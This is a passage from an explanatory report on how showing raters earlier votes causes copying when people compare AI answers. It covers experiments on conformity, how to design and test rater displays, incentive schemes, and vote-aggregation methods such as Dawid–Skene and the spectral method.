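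In every revision, diversity falls and individuals become more accurate on average. The group's average can stay the same, improve or get worse, depending on who changes their answer the most. The drop in diversity and the gain in individual accuracy therefore don't show whether the group's answer got better or worse.

Jayles and colleagues also ran their own experiment, in which people estimated quantities they knew little about, saw an average of the previous one or three estimates, and answered again. The French part of the study produced 5,394 pairs of estimates. The median response moved about a third of the way toward the average. Without telling participants, the researchers added artificial experts who always gave the true answer and made up 0–80% of each sequence. Estimates became more accurate after people saw the average, but mainly because of these experts. The experiment is therefore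 good evidence that people use reliable information when they receive it, but weaker evidence that people who know little can improve each other's estimates without experts.

### Why the findings conflict

Estimates and choices respond differently because small corrections can improve an average without changing any votes. If the three people in the table had to say whether the true value was above 110, two would wrongly say yes both before and after the revision, even though it improved the average to 116.

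It also matters whether people answer before seeing others' answers. In the experiments by Lorenz, Becker and Jayles, each participant did, so everyone's own judgement was recorded and influenced the social information that others could receive. In Simoiu and colleagues' experiment, people who saw the crowd's answer gave only one answer, so if they copied, there was no record of what they would have said alone. A running tally on a rating website works the same way.

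Some disagreements come from the choice of measure. On numerical questions, Simoiu and colleagues found that showing the crowd's current answer lowered the crowd's rank from 66 to 63 but also lowered its average relative error from 0.22 to 0.19. Both can happen if the display makes the crowd slightly worse on many questions and prevents very large errors on a few. The rank counts each question equally, while a few huge errors can dominate the average. Whether the display appears to help or harm therefore depends on which measure is reported.

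The result also depends on how difficult the questions are. Simoiu and colleagues describe an experiment by Asher Koriat in which group discussion improved accuracy on questions where individuals did better than chance and reduced it where they did worse. This is consistent with the cascade model, because Koriat compared groups with people answering alone. On misleading questions, the model's sequential crowd does worse than one person alone, although it beats a blind majority.

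A small change in what people see can determine whether a crowd is accurate. Andrew King and colleagues asked people to guess the number of sweets in a jar. Participants who saw the previous guess, the average guess or a random guess tended to overestimate, while those who saw the best guess so far were accurate as a group. But showing raters the best answer so far requires someone to already know the correct answer.

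### Paying for individual or group accuracy

*Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity* tested whether rewards change how much people copy each other. Bazazi and her colleagues put 141 people into 23 groups and asked them to mark places on a map of London, such as where most of the city's Korean residents live. Everyone answered, saw the map again and gave a final answer. In some trials, the second map had a star marking the average of the group's first answers. People earned entries in a prize draw based either on their own accuracy or on the accuracy of the group's average.

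When pay depended on individual accuracy, showing the star made people's answers more similar and moved the group's average further from the truth. The researchers put the probability of each effect above 99%. When pay depended on the group's accuracy, the probabilities were only 73% and 69%, which is little evidence that the star had either effect. Their explanation is that people paid individually gain by drawing on the group's answers, while people paid for the group's average have a reason to keep contributing independent views.

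These probabilities overstate the evidence for a difference between the two pay schemes. The effect is clear under one scheme and uncertain under the other, but that doesn't establish that the effects differ, and the main text reports each scheme separately. *The power of social influence*, a replication of a classic conformity experiment, also cites a study by Andersson and colleagues in which individual rewards reduced conformity when people predicted stock prices. Group pay may help raters stay independent, but these results don't justify relying on it while showing them a count.

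### Advice from a panel of AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested conformity to a visible panel of AI systems in *More Isn't Always Better*. They asked 348 Japanese crowdworkers to make 50 yes-or-no predictions each. Depending on the group, participants predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed-dater would want to meet a partner again. They first made a prediction, then read advice from one, three or five AI systems and gave a final answer. Each system was right on exactly 70% of the cases, and participants alone were right on about 64%.

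Three advisers produced better final answers than one on the income and dating tasks, raising accuracy from about 71% to 74% and from 64% to 68%. Neither three nor five advisers significantly improved accuracy on reoffending, and five did no better than three on any task. Agreement within the panel mattered more than its size. When participants initially disagreed with the panel's majority, they switched to it at these rates:

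| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three of three agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Two of three agree | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five of five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four of five agree | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three of five agree | 30% | 21% | 28% |

A unanimous panel was persuasive even when it was wrong. Participants who had started with the right answer kept it against three mistaken advisers in 21% of cases on the income task, compared with 60% when one adviser agreed with them. The figures were 42% and 75% on the reoffending task, and 32% and 65% on the dating task. Giving the advisers human faces, names and a conversational tone made no measurable difference to accuracy or to how often people followed them.

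The table also suggests that people respond to the percentage of advisers who agree more than to the lead. A three-to-nil panel and a four-to-one panel both have a lead of three, so they are equally strong evidence if the advisers are independent and equally reliable. Yet participants followed the unanimous panel more often on every task. They also followed two-to-one panels more often than three-to-two panels, although both lead by one. Agranov and colleagues saw something similar with coloured balls, where a given lead became less persuasive as the total number of draws grew. If raters treat votes this way, the first few votes on a pair are especially dangerous, because two votes for the same answer show up as 100%.

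This comparison is only suggestive, because different people saw the panels of three and five, and Tsuchiya and Baba didn't choose which cases the advisers would agree on. Unanimous cases may have been easier or had more convincing explanations. Each adviser also gave reasons, so participants were responding to arguments as well as to how many advisers agreed.

### What carries over to paid raters

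None of these experiments directly tested the theory by having paid raters compare two AI answers with and without a visible vote count. The closest in design is Simoiu and colleagues' multiple-choice experiment, in which paid crowdworkers also chose among fixed options without learning whether they were right. It supports the prediction that a running summary of the votes can lower the crowd's accuracy and preserve early mistakes. But its loss of five percentage points is a poor guide to how much accuracy would fall among people rating AI answers, because identifying a flag takes seconds and is very different from checking a long answer about medicine or code.

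Raters comparing AI answers could copy each other more or less than the people in these experiments did. Toyokawa and colleagues found stronger conformity when the options were harder to tell apart, and many pairs of AI answers are close in quality. Raters paid per comparison can also save time by following the count instead of reading both answers, an incentive that most of the experiments lacked. But a careful rater may notice a decisive error, which is much stronger private information than a single coloured ball. Raters working alone at home may also feel less pressure to fit in than people sitting around a table, although they still have reason to think that others know better.

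Tsuchiya and Baba's study is the closest in subject matter, because its participants read AI-written explanations and judged which prediction to trust. But they were following AI advisers, and raters may weigh a tally of anonymous people differently. For questions of taste, the music market and the comment experiment make it likely that a visible count would distort the measured share of preferences, at least where people vote in sequence. A developer can therefore expect with some confidence that a running tally would do harm, but would have to measure how much with their own raters and questions.

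## Deciding what raters see, and testing whether they copy

Developers can decide whether to show raters a count of earlier votes, though they can't control how raters interpret it. Many systems already hide earlier votes, but other people's opinions can still reach raters in less obvious ways.

### What existing systems show

According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site's main mode hides the two models' names until after the vote. Arena's *FAQ* says that votes count towards the public ranking only if the voter didn't know the names. The site also draws new models after every vote, even within the same chat, so learning the names doesn't bias the next comparison.

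The FAQ doesn't mention showing visitors how others voted on the same two answers. There would rarely be earlier votes to show, because visitors write their own prompts and receive new answers. However, anyone can look at the public leaderboard, so a visitor who recognises a model's style could vote for it because it ranks highly, even with its name hidden.

Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), shows raters different things at different times. Volunteers called contributors write notes on misleading posts and rate each other's notes. An algorithm publishes the notes that people with differing viewpoints found helpful. Only contributors can see a note while it still needs ratings (Mohammadi et al., 2026). Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feed of unpublished notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

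Early raters therefore see no public verdict, but they may still get a hint of how others rated a note. X's feed for raters favours notes that the first raters liked, so a contributor who knows this can learn something from seeing a note there. Once X publishes a note, everyone can see that it passed. According to *Contributor scores*, a page of the system's documentation, X also releases all rating data after 48 hours, so a determined contributor could look up the votes.

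Polis, a tool for online public consultations, shows participants one statement at a time and asks them to agree, disagree or pass. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used it in 2023 to survey about 1,000 Americans on how a chatbot should behave. Organisers can display a live map of opinion groups, which may show participants which views are popular before they finish voting.

In OpenAssistant, an open data-collection project, volunteers ranked several replies to the same prompt, and the project merged their rankings. A merged ranking doesn't show whether the volunteers saw each other's choices, so anyone who reuses such data should look for a record of what the raters saw as well as what they chose.

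*Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) draws on leaked documents to describe the dashboard that paid reviewers at OpenAI use. Reviewers read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what the user wants, then rate and critique several responses. Sometimes they also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user. Cox also saw Slack channels related to the project, and a shared chat channel could spread opinions about a response even if the dashboard showed no ratings. A developer who wants blind votes therefore needs to hide other reviewers' ratings and ban discussion of responses that are still being rated.

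### Choosing a design

Collecting only blind votes is the cheapest option, and it should be the default for training data and rankings because showing raters a running tally usually makes the majority less reliable. However, raters who vote blind can't learn from each other. If one rater in a hundred spots a fabricated citation, the other ninety-nine will vote without knowing about it.

A developer can instead collect a blind vote, show the count, and ask for a second vote. This preserves the blind votes and shows who changed their mind. It suits a pilot study, or difficult items that raters might judge better after another look. But it takes up to twice as long, and raters who expect a second chance may read less carefully the first time. The second round also doesn't change the result if everyone switches to the leading answer. With 101 raters in the two-answer example, each rater's chance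 of being right would rise from 60% to 98%, but the majority's would stay at 98%.

A developer can also show counts to a random subset of raters and hide them from everyone else. The difference between the two groups' votes measures the effect of the display, which is useful for a platform that already displays counts or is considering it. If a fifth of raters see the count and the developer leaves their votes out of the verdict, the test uses a fifth of the rating budget.

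The last design shows reasons without counts. It works best on factual questions that raters could check if they knew where to look, such as whether a quotation appears in a source. Raters need time to write and read the reasons, and a persuasive argument can be wrong. The selection of reasons can also reveal the vote, since five arguments for A and one for B suggest a five-to-one split. It is safer to show one reason for each answer, in random order and without saying how many people gave it.

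### A two-round study with planted errors

*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used the two-round design to study how experts respond to an AI system's ratings. Twelve people with teaching experience rated twelve educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They first rated every video blind. They then saw the AI's score and its reasons for each quality, recorded how much they agreed, and could revise their own rating.

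Before the second round, the researchers changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They told participants that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. After discarding unsuitable cases, they had 26 planted errors, nine too generous and 17 too harsh. Because all twelve experts judged each one, this gave 312 chances to catch an error.

| | Planted errors | Correct AI scores |
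|---|---|---|
| Items | 26 | 80 |
| Expert judgements | 312 | 960 |
| Expert disagreed with the AI | 44% | 10% |
| Expert changed their own rating | 21% | 17% |
| Expert's change followed the AI | About 4% | 16% |

The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, counting an error as caught when an expert's agreement was 1 or 2 out of 5. They caught 51% of the overly generous scores and 40% of the overly harsh ones. They also caught larger errors more often, spotting 29% of those that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

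Experts who missed a planted error usually didn't adopt it. Dong and colleagues report that 17% of revisions on these items moved towards the planted score. Experts revised 21% of their ratings on these items, so the AI misled them in about 4% of cases. But revision was optional, and people often leave an answer alone when changing it takes effort. A developer who wants to measure the influence of a count should therefore require a new vote in the second round.

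Showing the AI's reasons also exposed an error that all twelve experts had accepted in the blind round. The AI flagged that one video wrongly placed DNA replication in the first phase of meiosis, a type of cell division. No count of the experts' votes could have revealed this error.

On the 86 items that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw the AI's scores. Part of this improvement may be an artefact, because the researcher who set the correct scores had read the AI's comments. When Dong and colleagues used only the experts' blind ratings as the standard, the improvement was between 0.05 and 0.10 points. No group rated the videos twice without the AI, so practice could also explain some of the gain. The experts agreed more with each other in the second round, but seeing the same advice would have that effect whether the advice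 was right or wrong.

The participants saw one AI's score and its reasons, not a count of other people's votes, so a developer can't use the 44% to estimate how often raters would notice that a count favours the wrong answer. But the developer could easily adapt the method. Raters would vote blind on pairs with known answers, then vote again after seeing a count, which would favour the wrong answer on some pairs. A control group would vote twice without seeing a count, to show how often people change their minds anyway.

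### Calculating how many raters copy

The simplest test compares blind and exposed raters on the same pair of answers. Suppose 60% of blind raters choose A, and 80% of raters who see A in the lead choose A. One model is that a share c of the exposed raters copy the leader and the rest vote as they would have done blind. If b is the blind share and e the exposed share, then

$$e = c + (1-c)\,b, \qquad \text{so} \qquad c = \frac{e-b}{1-b} = \frac{0.8-0.6}{1-0.6} = 0.5$$

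Out of a hundred exposed raters, fifty copy A and the other fifty split thirty to twenty in its favor, which gives A eighty votes. Copying changed only twenty votes, because thirty of the copiers would have chosen A anyway. Those thirty votes still matter because they can be mistaken for independent support for A.

A small test gives an imprecise estimate of the copying rate. With 100 raters in each group, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 21% to 68%. With 1,000, the range narrows to 42% to 57%. These ranges assume that every vote comes from a different person. If the same raters judge many pairs, the developer needs a method that allows for differences between people.

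The blind raters whose votes produce the displayed count shouldn't also serve as the comparison group. On a pair that divides people evenly, the leading option among ten blind votes will have about 62% of them on average, just by chance. A second blind group would give that option 50% on average. Using the first group for the comparison would therefore make copying look less common than it is.

The same result could arise if nobody copied outright and everyone gave the count some weight. An increase from 60% to 80% multiplies the odds on A from 1.5 to 4. Pairs on which the displayed leader is less popular among blind raters can help to separate the two explanations:

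| Blind raters who choose the displayed leader | Exposed raters, if half copy | Exposed raters, if the count multiplies everyone's odds equally |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 65% | 53% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |
| 90% | 95% | 96% |

If a few raters do most of the copying, removing them may help, but if everyone leans a little towards the leading option, the developer has to change the display.

### Varying the count at random

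A more powerful test varies the count. Half of the raters see A leading by seven to three, and the other half see B leading by seven to three. If half of each group copies the leader and 60% of the rest choose A, A gets 80% of the votes in the first group and 30% in the second. The 50-point gap equals the copying rate, and calculating it doesn't require a blind group. Both groups judge the same pair of answers and raters are assigned at random, so differences in the answers or the raters can't explain the gap.

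At least one of those counts is false, which raises an ethical problem and may make raters distrust later displays. A developer can avoid this by showing each rater three real blind votes, drawn at random and described as a sample. If 60% of blind votes are for A, about 65% of raters will see a majority for A and 35% will see a majority for B, and the developer can compare the two groups.

For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, a test needs about 80 raters per group if the true increase is from 60% to 80%, and about 1,500 per group if it is from 60% to 65%. A small pilot that finds no effect therefore doesn't show that a display is harmless.

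### Looking for copying in votes already collected

If a developer has votes from a system that showed raters a running tally, comparing early votes with late ones may reveal copying. Suppose ten people vote in random order between responses A and B, and eight choose A. If their votes are independent, both votes for B will fall among the first five about 22% of the time. A result on one pair is weak evidence, but if this happened on 40 out of 100 such pairs, copying would be a likely explanation.

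Raters have to vote in random order, because otherwise late votes could differ from early ones if people who arrive late have different opinions. The test also misses raters who copy in exact proportion to the tally. Their votes follow a Pólya urn, in which every order of the same set of votes is equally likely, so the late votes look no more one-sided than the early ones.

On Community Notes, a change in ratings over time can be hard to interpret. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) covers 437,396 notes with 35 million ratings. X had published 43,782 of them, and 30.2% of those later lost their helpful status and disappeared. The researchers compared ratings in 15-minute intervals before and after publication. The number of ratings rose sharply once a note was public. Contributors whose past ratings resembled the note author's became more supportive,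 while those with opposing views gave more negative ratings.

Many contributors moved away from the visible verdict, which simple copying wouldn't produce. A test of only the average could miss such an effect. If half of the raters became 20 points more likely to support a note and the other half 20 points less likely, the average wouldn't change.

Publication also changes who rates a note, since contributors can come across it under the post. X publishes a note only after it passes a threshold, and some notes pass because of a lucky run of early ratings. Their later ratings would tend to be worse even if nobody reacted to publication. Chuai and colleagues reduce the first problem by analysing groups with different viewpoints separately, and their counterfactual analysis suggests that opposing raters contributed substantially to the disappearances. But the analysis doesn't show how any one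 contributor would have voted without seeing the public verdict.

Another sign of copying is more agreement than independent votes would produce. Two independent raters who each choose A 60% of the time agree in 52% of cases. If the second rater copies the first in half of cases and otherwise votes independently, they agree in 76%. But differences between questions can also raise agreement. If 90% of raters choose A on half of the questions and 30% do so on the other half, the average is still 60%, yet independent raters agree 70% of the time.

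The *EduPanel* revisions have this kind of pattern. On the 80 items where the AI was right, experts revised 17% of their ratings, or about 163. All of these revisions fell on about 15 items, so on average about eleven of the twelve experts changed their rating on each. If each expert had independently had a 17% chance of revising each rating, about nine of the 80 items would have had no revisions, but about 65 had none. The experts may have influenced each other, since they had a discussion, which the researcher who set the correct scores also drew on. But the same pattern could also have arisen because the AI pointed out obvious mistakes on those 15 items.

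For a fairer comparison, the developer can give several groups of raters the same pair and let each group see only its own tally, as in the music-market experiment. If a hundred raters in each group vote independently and 60% of raters overall favour A, A's share in each group will usually be between 50% and 70%. If it ranges from 20% in one group to 90% in another, differences between questions can't be the cause. This test can also detect proportional copying, which a comparison of early and late votes would miss.

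### Using test questions to catch careless raters

Payment can encourage copying even when the display doesn't, and how well a payment scheme works depends on what the developer can measure. One option is to have an expert check some of each rater's votes. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues calculate that on three of four preference datasets, even under favourable assumptions, an expert would have to check 100 to 500 votes to tell whether a rater was paying attention. If a rater produces 1,000 votes a week, that is 10% to 50% of a week's work, and the developer might as well pay the expert to do the rating.

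The difficulty is that attentive people also disagree with experts on close questions. If 60% of attentive raters choose A and the expert always chooses A, an attentive rater agrees with the expert 60% of the time and someone who guesses agrees 50% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore propose giving raters some pairs twice. The chance that a rater gives the same answer both times is

$$P(\text{same answer}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta\,(1-\delta)}{2}$$

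where η is the share of pairs that the rater reads properly and δ/2 is the chance that an attentive rater gives a different answer the second time. If δ is 0.1, a fully attentive rater is consistent 95% of the time, one who reads 80% of the pairs is consistent 86% of the time, and one who always guesses is consistent half the time. But someone who copies the same visible leader twice will be perfectly consistent without reading anything. Repeated pairs can therefore measure attention only if raters see no count either time.

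For questions with clear answers, developers can mix test questions in with ordinary work. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that test questions need an undisputed answer and should look like every other question. They suggest using between a few dozen and a hundred. With fewer, raters may recognize the test questions and answer only those carefully.

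The researchers found candidates by selecting the pairs on which a reward model had the highest confidence. In most of the six datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the human label on more than 90% of the tenth of pairs with the highest confidence. They suggest that experts then check the selected pairs. This matters because a reward model that has learned a popular misconception can have high confidence in a wrong answer, and the test would then penalise the raters who know better.

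In an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, Liu and colleagues compared these realistic questions with more obvious attention checks, such as an instruction to select the first option. Raters who passed all their test questions were more accurate on ordinary questions than raters who failed at least one, and this gap was larger with the realistic questions. Realistic questions are therefore better at finding careless raters, but passing them doesn't show that someone can judge a difficult proof, because the method selects easy pairs.

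Test questions also reveal little about copying if the leading answer in the displayed count is always right. Suppose raters judging alone get 95% of the test questions right, but half of them copy the leading answer when they see the count. The group will average 97.5% when the leading answer is right and 47.5% when it is wrong. To detect copying, a developer needs some test questions on which the leading answer is wrong, similar to the planted errors in *EduPanel*.

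### Why paying for agreement rewards copying

Paying raters a bonus for voting with the majority is an option when answers have no label to check against, but it can reward copying. Suppose A leads by seven votes to three and raters expect others to follow the leader. A rater who votes for A will almost certainly get the bonus, while one who follows private information will get it 60% of the time if A is better and 40% of the time if B is better.

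The bonus also discourages the people most able to correct a mistake, because an expert loses money by breaking a cascade on the wrong answer. Blind voting hides the tally, but raters still earn more by guessing what others will choose. If they expect most people to favour the longer or more confident answer, it pays to choose that answer even after finding an error in it.

Community Notes has used a reward of this kind without paying anyone. When the system was still called Birdwatch, contributors had to reach a score of five before they could write notes, according to Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process more visible notes*. *Contributor scores* explains a separate rating score, which depends on how often a contributor's ratings match a note's final status. A contributor who matches 30 of 40 eligible ratings scores 0.75. Rating a note helpful when others strongly agree that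 it is abusive subtracts ten matches, which would reduce the score to 0.5.

Ratings are eligible only if contributors made them within 48 hours of the note's creation and before they could have known its final status. This prevents contributors from raising their scores by copying the published result, but not by predicting what others will say. A contributor who correctly rejects a popular but mistaken note still loses points.

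A safer scheme pays a fixed hourly wage, which gives raters less reason to rush than a fee per comparison, and adds a bonus for accuracy on test questions that experts have checked. Better pay won't help raters who can't tell what the developer wants. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* puts the rate for Project Lily at over $50 an hour, but a reviewer complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves.

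The bonus can depend on passing a threshold or rise with the score. A threshold lets raters reduce their effort until they are only just likely to pass. In a theoretical model, Liu and colleagues compare each kind of bonus with an ideal contract, under which the developer could observe quality directly. As the number n of checked votes grows, the shortfall from this ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/n for a bonus that rises steadily with the score, but only in proportion to 1/√(n log n) for a threshold. Increasing the checks from 25 to 100 would therefore cut the shortfall to about a quarter with a rising bonus and about two-fifths with a threshold.

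Matters of taste have no correct answer for experts to check, so a developer can base the bonus on blind repeated pairs instead, if the repeats are far enough apart that raters can't remember what they chose.

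## Combining the votes into one judgement

A developer can put blind votes straight into an aggregation rule, the procedure that turns many votes into one judgement. Votes that raters cast after seeing a count are harder to combine, because some only repeat earlier votes.

### Majority vote and weighted votes

The simplest rule is to pick the answer with more votes. If all raters are equally accurate and vote independently, as in the two-answer example, no other rule does better. But a majority vote can be less accurate than an unusually good rater. Suppose rater X is right 95% of the time, while Y and Z are each right 75% of the time. Their majority is right 92% of the time, so the developer would do better to use X's vote alone.

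If the developer knew how accurate each rater was, the best rule would give a rater who is right with probability p a weight of

$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

and pick the answer with the larger total. X gets a weight of 2.94, and Y and Z get 1.10 each, so X outvotes the other two. A rater who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so it takes eight of them to outvote X. Someone who guesses gets zero, and someone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, because their vote is evidence for the other answer.

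### Estimating accuracy from the votes

Developers rarely know these accuracies in advance. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a method that estimates them from the votes alone, provided the same raters judge many of the same pairs. It works as follows:

1. Estimate the better answer to each pair, usually by majority vote.
2. Estimate each rater's accuracy from how often they voted for those answers.
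3. Use the accuracies to weight the votes, and recalculate the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the new probabilities until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose X, Y and Z judge 80 pairs. All three agree on 43 pairs, X is outvoted on seven, Y on 15 and Z on 15. Going by the majority, X is right on 73 of the 80 pairs (91%), and Y and Z are each right on 65 (81%). With those accuracies, X has a 36% chance of being right on a pair where Y and Z both disagree. Each of the seven pairs then counts as 0.36 of a correct vote for X and 0.64 of a correct vote for Y and Z, which changes the accuracies, and so on:

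| | X's accuracy | Y's and Z's accuracy | Chance that X is right when outvoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 91% | 81% | 36% |
| After one repetition | 91% | 78% | 44% |
| After two | 91% | 77% | 48% |
| After three | 92% | 77% | 51% |
| Final estimate | 95% | 75% | 68% |

After three repetitions, the method gives X's answer on the seven disputed pairs. It works because X agrees with Y and with Z more often than Y and Z agree with each other, as we would expect if X were the most accurate of the three.

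The example gives each rater a single accuracy. The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each possible right answer, so it can correct for someone who tends to click on the left-hand answer. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) writes out the two repeated steps. Let θ_m(j | k) be the chance that rater m votes for j when k is the better answer, and π_k the share of pairs on which k is better. The probability that k is the better answer to pair i, given the votes z on that pair, is

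$$P_i(k) \propto \pi_k \prod_m \theta_m(z_{im} \mid k)$$

and the new error rates are

$$\theta_m(j \mid k) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, z_{im}=j} P_i(k)}{\sum_i P_i(k)}$$

An extension called GLAD also assigns each pair a difficulty, so a good rater doesn't lose much credit for getting a hard one wrong.

According to *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026), three raters are enough to estimate their error rates and the share of pairs on which the first answer is better, if their votes are informative and independent given the right answer. Three raters can vote in eight patterns, whose frequencies give seven independent numbers. That matches the number of unknowns, since each rater has two error rates and the share of pairs is the seventh. Two raters give only three numbers for five unknowns. Even with three raters, the same vote frequencies would result if everyone were usually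 wrong, so the developer has to assume that they are usually right. The repeated steps can also settle on a solution that isn't the best fit.

*Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) compared the rules on simulated votes, with three, five or seven votes per item. Dawid–Skene recovered the right label six to seven percentage points more often than majority vote. Without adversarial raters, its advantage fell to 3.0–3.5 points. The simulated raters voted independently, as Dawid–Skene assumes. The simulations in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) also favoured learned weights when independent raters differed in quality. But if every rater is right 60% of the time, the correct weights are all equal, and learned weights can do no better than a majority vote. They also can't help with a website visitor who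 votes only once.

### The spectral method

Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, use a quicker way to weight raters, which Fabio Parisi and colleagues introduced in 2014. It codes a vote for the first answer as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, and measures how strongly each two raters' votes vary together across all the pairs. If the raters err independently and each answer is equally likely to be better, the covariance between raters i and j is

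$$(2p_i - 1)(2p_j - 1)$$

Accurate raters' votes therefore covary strongly, and a guessing rater's votes don't covary with anyone's. In the three-rater example, the covariance is 0.45 between X and each of the others, and 0.25 between Y and Z. Multiplying the two covariances that involve X and dividing by the third gives 0.45 × 0.45 / 0.25 = 0.81, which is 0.9 squared. X's accuracy must be (1 + 0.9)/2, or 95%, the same figure Dawid–Skene reached by iteration.

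With more raters, the method puts all the covariances in a table and calculates the table's lead eigenvector, the single set of weights that best accounts for them. Each rater's vote counts in proportion to their weight. These weights differ less from one another than the ideal ones do. In the three-rater example, X's weight is only about 1.2 times Y's or Z's, so Y and Z would still outvote X, and the result would be no better than a majority vote.

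The method did better in Chhan and colleagues' simulations, which used crowds of 7, 11 or 15 raters with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%. It made fewer errors than majority vote in about 90% of the crowds, usually by up to four percentage points, and its advantage grew as raters differed more in accuracy. In most crowds, it also beat the best individual rater. The researchers then used the combined votes to train simulated robots to walk or run. When one crowd's spectral labels were about four points more accurate than its majority-vote labels, the robots trained on the spectral labels performed better on all three tasks. When the two methods were about equally accurate for a crowd, the choice between them made little difference.

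These are preliminary results from simulated raters, and the averages leave out the best two and worst two of every ten training runs. The method needs every rater to judge every pair, which is rare in large projects. It assumes that raters err independently, although it can sometimes reveal a minority of raters with different preferences.

### Shared bias looks like knowledge

Both methods treat agreement as a sign of accuracy. *Crowd & Prejudice* (Della Penna and Reid, 2012) shows why this can't always work. It defines a prejudice as a cue that raters share but that carries no information about the right answer. For instance, people asked to translate a foreign word might all choose the word in their own language that sounds most like it, even if some of them know it's wrong.

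The argument compares two crowds that produce the same votes, one in which every rater knows the truth and reports it, and another in which every rater follows the same prejudice. A method that has only the votes must treat the two crowds alike, so it must rate either the prejudiced crowd as reliable or the knowledgeable one as unreliable. If every rater picks the longer answer, for example, Dawid–Skene estimates that they are all perfectly accurate, and it would give the same estimate if they had chosen the same answers by checking the facts.

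The method can also create the bias it fails to detect. If the developer keeps only raters whom the method rates as skilled, raters gain by agreeing with each other, just as they would from a bonus for voting with the majority. Even a knowledgeable rater may then do best by following the prejudice. Della Penna and Reid also describe an equilibrium in which informed raters tell the truth and the rest answer at random, but they leave open which outcome a real crowd would reach.

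A small set of pairs with known answers solves the problem in their model. The developer can use these pairs to find some reliable raters, judge other raters by how often they agree with the reliable ones, and continue until everyone has been assessed. This requires different raters to judge enough of the same pairs. *VGGSounder* (2025), a set of labelled video clips, combines known answers with Dawid–Skene by fixing the labels of a trusted subset and using each annotator's record on that subset as a starting estimate of their error rates. The known answers need to cover the kinds of questions on which raters may be biased, because a set of easy questions about dates won't expose a shared misconception about medicine.

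### How many votes the crowd is worth

When raters' errors are correlated, a developer has less evidence than the number of votes suggests. The usual measure of this is the effective number of votes,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of votes and ρ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. The correlation is 0 if raters err independently and 1 if they always make the same mistakes. The average of n correlated votes varies as much by chance as the average of n_eff independent ones. If ρ is 0.1, a hundred votes are worth about 9.2, and a thousand are worth about 9.9. No number of votes can be worth more than 1/ρ, which here is ten.

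Modest copying can produce a correlation of 0.1. If each rater repeats the same earlier vote 32% of the time and otherwise votes independently, ρ is 0.32², or about 0.1. In the 60% example, the majority of a hundred such raters would be right about 61% of the time, compared with 73% for a majority of nine independent raters. If the copied vote is wrong, A's expected share falls to about 41%, and the independent votes are rarely enough to give A a majority. A developer can use the formula to calculate how much the vote share varies, but not how often the majority is right.

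The effective number can also understate the majority's reliability, because raters who never copy still tend to make mistakes on the same hard pairs. If raters are right 90% of the time on half of the pairs and 70% on the other half, ρ is about 0.06 and a hundred votes appear to be worth only 14, even though their majority would be right on nearly every pair. A developer can isolate the effect of copying by comparing ρ for blind and exposed raters on the same pairs.

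In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to AI systems that act as judges. Nine models from seven families each decided how two sentences were logically related, for 1,000 pairs of sentences. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. Kohli estimates that the panel would have been right about 94% of the time if the models had erred independently. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. *SynthAVE* (2026) found much the same with 21 AI judges, whose votes were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. None of the judges saw another's vote, so copying can't explain these correlations.

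Kohli estimates that ten human votes on the same kind of task are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones. That may be too high, because the study treated the majority choice of a hundred human annotators as the right answer, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct. Kohli also drew the ten votes from the combined totals for each pair instead of tracking individual raters, so the estimate can't include biases that only some raters share.

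### Why Dawid–Skene rates copiers as skilled

Suppose seven raters judge a long series of pairs. Four are each right 70% of the time and vote independently. A fifth is right 60% of the time, and the last two copy the fifth on every pair.

| Votes and rule | How often the result is right |
|---|---|
| Majority of the five raters who judge for themselves | 81% |
| Majority of all seven | 69% |
| Dawid–Skene on all seven | 60% |

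Dawid–Skene does worse than a plain majority because three of the raters agree on every pair. Independent raters would almost never do so unless they were all nearly perfect, so the method estimates that these three are always right and gives everyone else no weight. The four more accurate raters appear only slightly better than chance because they often disagree with these three.

Kohli found a milder version of this problem among the AI judges. On the main dataset, Dawid–Skene was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for majority vote. On another dataset it did slightly better, at 89.5% against 88.7%. Weighting the judges by their accuracy on pairs with known answers barely helped either. Across four datasets, neither method recovered more than 11% of the accuracy the panel had lost to correlated errors. A third method, which chose weights to offset the correlations, recovered 21%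 on one dataset but did worse than majority vote on another.

### Correcting for copying

The easiest remedy is to discard the votes of anyone who had seen a count. In the seven-rater example, the developer would lose two votes, and the result would be right 81% of the time instead of 69%. But the developer needs a record of what each rater saw. If the website has always shown a running tally, there may be only one blind vote on each pair.

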